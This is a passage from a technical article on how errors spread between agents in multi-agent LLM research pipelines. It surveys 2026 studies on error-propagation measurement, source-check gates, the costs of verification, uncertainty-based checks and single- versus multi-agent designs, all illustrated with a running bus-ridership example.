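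A developer could also choose where to intervene by measuring how each agent responds to errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* calls its version of this REPA, short for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents. It works as follows:

1. Run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. Have a judge model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. The scores go from 0 to 1 and cover factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance.
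3. Use regression to estimate two matrices for each agent. For agent *v*, A describes how the planted error and changes in other agents' outputs alter its input, and M describes how a change in its input alters its output:

   x(in) = A f and x(out) = M x(in),

   where *f* lists the changes that reach the agent.
4. Multiply the matrices along each path from the planted error to the final answer, and add up the paths.

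In an invented example that uses single numbers instead of matrices, a worker passes on 0.8 of a change in its source, 0.3 of the change in its output appears in the integrator's combined input, and the integrator passes on 0.9 of that. The final answer changes by 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.22. If three such workers read the same faulty source, the three paths add up to about 0.65.

REPA also multiplies factors, but each factor measures how much of a change an agent passes on, so errors don't have to be independent. The method assumes that agents respond roughly in proportion to the size of the change, which language models may not do.

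The researchers tested REPA with three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a chain, a debate and a hierarchy. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the error affected the final output and compared this ranking with REPA's prediction. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler regression that related the planted error directly to the final output had a correlation of 0.47.

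They also built ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions. Seven of its ten parts cover subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and the other three come from existing tests in which each question requires several facts. The correlation on this set averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

REPA was much better at ranking effects than at predicting their size. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the simpler regression's 0.25 to 0.26. On photosynthesis questions, the correlation was 0.82 but the average error was 0.39. A developer could use REPA to decide which of two agents' errors would do more harm, but not to predict how many answers will be wrong. The judge model also received information about the planted error, which may have influenced its scores despite an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

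In another experiment, the researchers used REPA to select one agent and gave it documents retrieved for the question. This system was on average 19 percentage points more accurate than the same system without retrieval, and it used 16 percent more tokens. The experiment doesn't measure the benefit of a source check, because the inputs contained no planted errors and the baseline had no retrieved documents. Much of the gain may come from having some evidence.

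Giving the documents to the selected agent worked better than giving them to the agents at the start of the workflow, on all three models and with fewer tokens. Giving them to every agent used many more tokens. Compared with the selective version, it was 4 points less accurate on one model, 2 points more accurate on another, and more accurate by a larger margin on the third. The first agent is therefore not always the best place for extra evidence, which is a reason to be careful with the advice to protect the first handoff before any other. The experiment didn't include a randomly chosen agent, so it can't show how much REPA's selection contributed.

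### From a chain to a star

None of these experiments tested source checks in a star layout, where one supervisor coordinates several research workers, so applying their results to that layout takes some inference. The table separates what the studies measured from what a designer would have to assume.

| Handoff in a star | What to check | What studies measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
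| Worker to integrator | Whether the cited source supports each claim | Gates with reference values removed most planted numbers from a financial chain | Gates that re-open sources would remove unsupported claims from a star |
| Supervisor to a further worker | Whether the claims in the assignment have already passed a check | A false claim planted at the supervisor spread to every agent | Checking assignments would limit the spread |
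| Integrator to reader | Whether each sentence follows from the checked claims | Most traced errors in three research systems arose during merging | An end check that can correct would remove many of them |

In a star, the integrator does the work of both the Analyst and the Writer in one step, so the worker's return corresponds to the first gate in the chain. The return is also the last point at which the Arden claim is certain to be separate from other claims and have its own link.

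*PANINI-DR* (2026), a research system that divides a question among several Researcher agents, has a gate at this point that works without an answer key. Ordinary code checks that the answer is of the expected type and has evidence attached. A Verifier agent then judges whether the cited passages support the answer and rule out plausible alternatives. For example, if the question is who was president on the day of a signing, the answer "Ronald Reagan" fails if that day falls outside his term. When an answer fails, the worker gets the reasons and a limited number of further attempts. Each check concerns one subquestion, so the gates for different workers can run at the same time.

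Those gates may still miss the same errors, as the three copies of the number matcher did. If one model checks every report and tends to mistake forecasts for results, it will pass the same mistake from Arden, Brill and Corley. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, adds that workers can inherit the same faulty source. A gate that checks only whether the source supports the claim would pass all of their reports.

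The second handoff in the table has no counterpart in the financial chain. When Xie and colleagues planted a false claim at the supervisor in two star-topology systems, it spread to 100 percent of the agents. When they planted it at one worker, it spread to 9.7 percent in one system and 15.9 percent in the other. These figures measure adoption by agents, so they don't show that a worker's error is harmless, because the integrator can publish the Arden claim even if no other worker reads it.

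They do suggest that a claim becomes more dangerous once the supervisor reuses it. Suppose the supervisor reads the Arden report and starts a fourth worker with the instruction "find out which bus routes account for the 12 percent rise." The new worker starts from a false premise and may well find routes that seem to fit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same risk, in which a worker's error can stay local if the orchestrator compares reports with independent evidence but becomes global if it broadcasts the error.

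In the REPA experiments, an error planted in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error planted at a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The six arrangements tested included a hierarchy but no star-shaped research pipeline with live web sources. Even so, the results are consistent with those of Xie and colleagues and support checking a claim before the supervisor puts it into another assignment.

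A final check is still necessary because merging creates new errors. Most of the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced arose after the worker reports were written, so checking those reports could not have caught them. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes a system with checks at both the research and writing stages. During research, fixed rules test the citations and a model compares the findings with the retrieved pages. During writing, a verifier compares the report with the findings.

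This division of work would suit the bus example. The gate would check the Arden claim against page 14 of the plan and narrow it to a forecast. The end check would then only need to detect whether the integrator had turned the forecast back into a result or included it in an average of measured rises. The checked records would be enough for this, without reopening the plan, but any error the gate missed would carry over.

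Developers can test parts of this on their own systems before relying on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends delaying one worker and corrupting another's input, then checking whether the orchestrator can distinguish missing, late and conflicting evidence. To compare timings fairly, developers could plant the same unsupported claims in worker reports and run the same source checker when workers return their reports, at the end of the pipeline, or at both points. The checker would have the same ability to send claims back in each test.

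## How much checking is worth its cost?

A source check uses tokens and time, and it sometimes flags a claim that was sound. Checking a claim is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than those costs:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × A.

Here *p* is the probability that the claim is unsupported, *d* is the check's catch rate, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. *L* is the loss avoided when the check catches an unsupported claim, *c* is the cost of the check, and *A* is the cost of a false alarm. If the pipeline fixes only half of the errors it flags, *L* is half as large.

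### A company name and a 12 percent rise

Suppose a check costs 5 cents, and a false alarm costs 20 cents because the worker has to search again. With *p* = 0.10, *d* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.05, the right side is 5.9 cents. The left side is 0.07 × *L*, so a check is worth its cost when the loss avoided exceeds about 84 cents. The table applies this calculation to two claims from the bus example, with invented losses.

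| | Name of Arden's bus company | 12 percent rise in ridership |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided by catching an error | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| Expected saving | 3.5 cents | $70 |
| Expected cost | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

The 12 percent figure matters more because the advice to order more buses depends on it. A developer doesn't need a good estimate of *p* to decide whether to check a claim like this. Even if only 1 in 1,000 such claims were unsupported, the check would save 70 cents on average and cost about 6 cents.

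Costly false alarms can make a check not worth running, though. If the integrator deletes every flagged claim, and losing a sound figure also does $1,000 of damage, false alarms cost an average of $45 per check. The check is then harmful if *p* is below about 6.7 percent. Returning flagged claims to the worker avoids this by keeping *A* near 20 cents.

Under this rule, different claims also call for different checks. Searching a saved page for the quoted passage takes very little compute, so code can do it for every claim. Re-opening 50 full pages uses a quarter of the tokens that ten workers use to read twenty pages each, so this check is better saved for claims with a large *L*.

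### What a pass is worth

Suppose 90 of 100 claims are sound. At the same rates, an average of 85.5 sound claims and 3 of the 10 unsupported ones pass. A claim that passes is therefore sound with probability 85.5 / 88.5, or about 96.6 percent.

Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, a design for software that manages model calls, puts the same calculation in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by

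(1 − f) / (1 − d) = 0.95 / 0.30 ≈ 3.2.

The odds rise from 9:1 to 28.5:1. If a second check had the same rates and made its mistakes independently, passing it too would raise the odds to about 90:1, a probability of 98.9 percent.

Aksu simulated repeated checks on a system whose first answer was right 55 percent of the time. Each pass multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 6, and the system generated a new answer after every rejection.

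| Checks an answer must pass | Probability that it is right | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88.0% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 97.8% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 11.7 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 17.3 |

The first check adds 33 percentage points for 2.8 calls, and the fourth adds 0.3 points for 5.6 calls. This simulation used no language model and assumed that the checks' mistakes were independent.

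Two checks are probably not independent when the same model checks the same evidence both times. If it mistakes the forecast on page 14 for a count once, it will probably do so again. Suppose it always misreads 2 of the 10 unsupported claims and catches each of the other 8 with probability 0.875, which still gives *d* = 0.70 overall. After two checks, about 2.1 unsupported claims remain, instead of the 0.9 expected with independent checks, and confidence rises only to about 97.5 percent. The three number matchers in Singh and Pawar's financial chain had this problem, since together they caught hardly more than the first one alone.

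A second reading by the same model can still help if it starts from a different context. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes a review agent at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, about 58 percent of them severe, and further rounds often find new bugs. The review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. Yan attributes this partly to the reviewer's shorter context and partly to its having to work out what the code does from the code itself.

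These figures come from the company itself and don't include a false-alarm rate. Yan also plays down shared bias by assuming that models are well trained, but the question-answering studies described earlier found that even different models often make the same mistakes. In a source check, the second checker should get the claim and the full page, but not the first checker's reasoning or chosen excerpt.

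### Choosing which claims to check

When a pipeline can't afford to re-open every source, it needs a way to choose.

| Claims checked | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All | No claim escapes because of the selection | Highest cost, and the most false alarms |
| A random sample | Gives an unbiased estimate of how often claims fail | Leaves most errors in place |
| Those the conclusion depends on | Targets the largest losses | Needs a record of which claims support which |
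| Those where workers disagree | Disagreement is cheap to detect | Misses errors that workers share |
| Those with high estimated risk | Can target likely errors | Only as good as the estimate |

Checking a random sample of claims removes few of the errors in a single report. If 10 of 100 claims are unsupported, checking 20 catches 1.4 errors on average. But over many reports, the developer can use the samples to estimate *p*, and people can review some of the sampled claims to estimate *d* and *f*. Random sampling also includes claims on which every worker agreed.

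Choosing to check the claims that the conclusion depends on follows most directly from the cost rule. Aksu similarly recommends spending more on parts of a task that many later steps use. In the bus example, the formula for the three-town average would show that the conclusion depends on the Arden figure.

Disagreement between workers is a weaker guide to what needs checking. It can't help if each town has only one worker, or if two workers agree because they both mistake the council's forecast for a result.

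### When nine workers agree

Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated how much difference this makes in a model where nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. Each worker is normally wrong 20 percent of the time. In 10 percent of cases, a shared failure such as a bad source makes each worker wrong much more often. A verifier that is wrong 2 percent of the time can replace the majority's answer with its own.

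Krishnamaneni and Kurni compared three ways of choosing cases for the verifier: taking those with close votes (5–4 or 6–3), selecting at random, and ranking cases by how much a check should reduce the error. All three used the same number of checks.

| | Workers wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure | Workers wrong 90% of the time in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 26.15% | 24.06% |
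| Final error with no checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Final error, close votes checked | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Final error, random cases checked | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Final error, ranked cases checked | 7.93% | 6.73% |

Checking close votes does better than random checking in the first column and worse in the second. In a shared failure, the chance that all nine workers are wrong is 13 percent (0.8⁹) in the first column and 39 percent (0.9⁹) in the second. Unanimous answers are therefore wrong 10 percent of the time in the first column and 24 percent in the second, where the ranking puts them first for checking.

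More checking can raise the error rate. Suppose that in a shared failure, workers are wrong 80 percent of the time and the verifier is always wrong. Sending the verifier every case then gives an error rate of 11.80 percent, slightly higher than with no checks, while sending it only the 5–4 votes gives 10.39 percent.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni computed these results exactly from all 512 possible voting patterns, without running any language models. The results show that either method can perform better, but not which one would do so in a real pipeline. To rank the methods, a developer would also have to estimate error rates from labeled cases, and worker reports are rarely simple votes.

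### Asking a worker the same question again

Another sign of risk is whether one worker gives the same answer each time. Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, built HASSUM, in which a supervisor uses this signal to decide whether to accept a worker's response. For each response, the system draws four more samples with some randomness and computes two measures:

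- Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in group *i*, it equals −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. It is zero when every sample means the same thing.
- Semantic density measures how close together the samples are when another model represents their meanings as points in space. Vague or loosely related answers lower it.

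The supervisor accepts a response if entropy is at most 1.1 and density is at least 0.8. Otherwise it typically asks again, tries another worker or consults several. The entropy limit is loose. If two of five answers called the Arden figure a count, two called it a forecast and one called it unclear, the entropy would be about 1.05, and only the density test could reject the response.

| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy without the measures | Accuracy with them |
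|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Refusing disguised harmful requests | 25% | 61% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 19% | 41% |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with unstated steps | 70% | 78% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR | Long deductions | 73% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro Law | Legal multiple choice | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 96% | 93% |
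| MuSiQue | Combining several facts | 55% | 45% |
| HotpotQA | Combining several facts | 68% | 54% |

The last two benchmarks are the closest to research, and they had the largest losses. The supervisor's repeated questions corrected few errors there and turned many right answers into wrong ones. Under the cost rule, the harm from false alarms outweighed the benefit of the errors caught.

The method also misses errors that a worker repeats across samples. In one test that used only entropy, a worker wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder of the University of Pittsburgh. Its samples agreed closely enough for the claim to pass, and the supervisor based a wrong answer on it.

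This limitation may matter more with stronger workers. When Knowlton and colleagues replaced the small local models with GPT-5.4, average entropy fell from 0.949 to 0.058, so entropy would rarely trigger a check. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, at 75 or 78 percent (the paper reports both figures).

Most configurations ran only once, on 100 to 500 questions. HASSUM also had no baseline that asked again just as often but at random, so some of its gains may come from the extra attempts.

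Running a research worker's whole search five times costs about five times as much as running it once. Rewriting the report from the same pages is cheaper, but every version will lack whatever the search missed.

### Estimating risk after the run

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate risk from the exchanges between agents. Their method, IE-Prop, examines what one agent sent and what the next agent wrote in response. A trained model then estimates how that exchange changes the second agent's risk of error, once on the assumption that the sender was right and once on the assumption that it was wrong. IE-Prop weights the two estimates by the sender's own estimated risk:

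risk = σ(b + Σ [(1 − r) δ₀ + r δ₁]).

Here *b* is the evidence about the receiving agent alone, *r* is the sender's risk, δ₀ and δ₁ are the effects of a right and a wrong sender, and σ converts the total to a probability. The sum runs over all senders. For example, let *b* = −2, which by itself means a 12 percent risk, and let one worker have δ₀ = −0.5 and δ₁ = 2. The integrator's risk is then about 15 percent if that worker's risk is 0.3, and about 38 percent if it is 0.8. A negative δ₁ can represent an integrator that noticed the worker's error and corrected it.

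The evaluation measured AUROC, which is how often a wrong final answer received a higher risk estimate than a right one (0.5 is chance). IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher on average than a version that used only the final agent's output. In the hierarchy, where a summarizer merges answers from parallel specialists, IE-Prop scored between about 0.49 and 0.89 on mathematics and medical questions, depending on the task, the model and the uncertainty measure.

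The tests of IE-Prop used only small Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Training requires examples labeled as right or wrong, and the labels covered answers to questions, so they don't show whether a source supported a claim. IE-Prop needs the receiver's response, so it can't stop a claim before the integrator uses it, but it could help a developer choose which finished reports to check again.

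### Avoiding the handoff

A developer could instead try to remove the handoff. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued for one agent working through a task in sequence. In Yan's example, two subagents build parts of a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One produces a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the other a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them. Yan recommends sharing full records of agents' work instead of individual messages, and avoiding parallel agents that make conflicting decisions. For tasks too long for one context window, Yan suggests using a separate model to compress the history, but admits this is hard to get right. Compression also reintroduces a summary that can lose the word "forecast."

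Anthropic published its case for multi-agent research a day later. Its strongest example was a request to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Subagents divided the list and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed. Anthropic warned that the design is a poor fit for tasks where agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work, such as most coding.

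The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. In the 2026 article, Yan accepts multi-agent systems in which extra agents contribute information or advice but only one makes changes. He notes that most current systems use subagents only for reading, such as web search. A research worker also only reads, so its report can still lose information, but it can't make edits that conflict with another worker's.

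Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to prefer one agent. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message written from that context. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

so the message can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. The single agent's advantage depends on its having everything the workers read and using it perfectly. In practice, a single agent may run out of room or overlook the relevant page.

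Tran and Kiela also tested four models on questions that require several facts, giving each design the same limit on reasoning tokens. The table shows average accuracy on two question sets. The parallel-subtask design, which has a planner, workers and an aggregator, is closest to a supervisor-worker pipeline.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
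| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The 100-token limit was too low for useful reasoning. In a separate test with one model, a chain of agents beat the single agent when random words replaced 70 percent of the context. When the experimenters instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is more like web research, the single agent still did better. None of the agents used tools, so the study did not test the main reason for using workers, which is to read more sources.

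Multi-agent systems use more tokens than single agents, which complicates the comparison. Anthropic's multi-agent systems use 15 times the tokens of a chat and its single agents use 4 times, a difference of almost four times. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports a later Anthropic estimate of 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks, and attributes the increase to agents duplicating context, exchanging messages and summarizing results. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Some of the benefit of multiple agents may therefore come from using more tokens, which a single agent could also do while it has room in its context window.

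*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proposes comparing a multi-agent system with the best single agent on the same total budget. It counts a message of *m* tokens as using about 2*m* tokens of that budget. Ten 1,000-token reports would use about 20,000 tokens, and ten 5,000-token reports about 100,000. Longer reports can preserve more evidence, but they leave less of the budget for workers.

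The bus question may not need workers. Twelve pages for each of three towns, at 5,000 tokens a page, come to 180,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token window. A single agent would still have page 14 in its context when it wrote the answer, though it could misread the forecast just as the worker did. With ten workers reading twenty pages each, the pages would fill the window. Delegation can also make the reading more thorough, as it did in the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied.

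Shared files are a compromise between giving the integrator every source page and giving it only the worker's report. Krishnamaneni and Kurni describe a design in which a worker receives its task by message and attaches its evidence to a record that other agents can open. If the worker also saves its source pages and report there, the integrator can keep its context short by opening only the pages it needs. It still has to decide which pages to open, and under the cost rule it should open the council plan before relying on the 12 percent figure.
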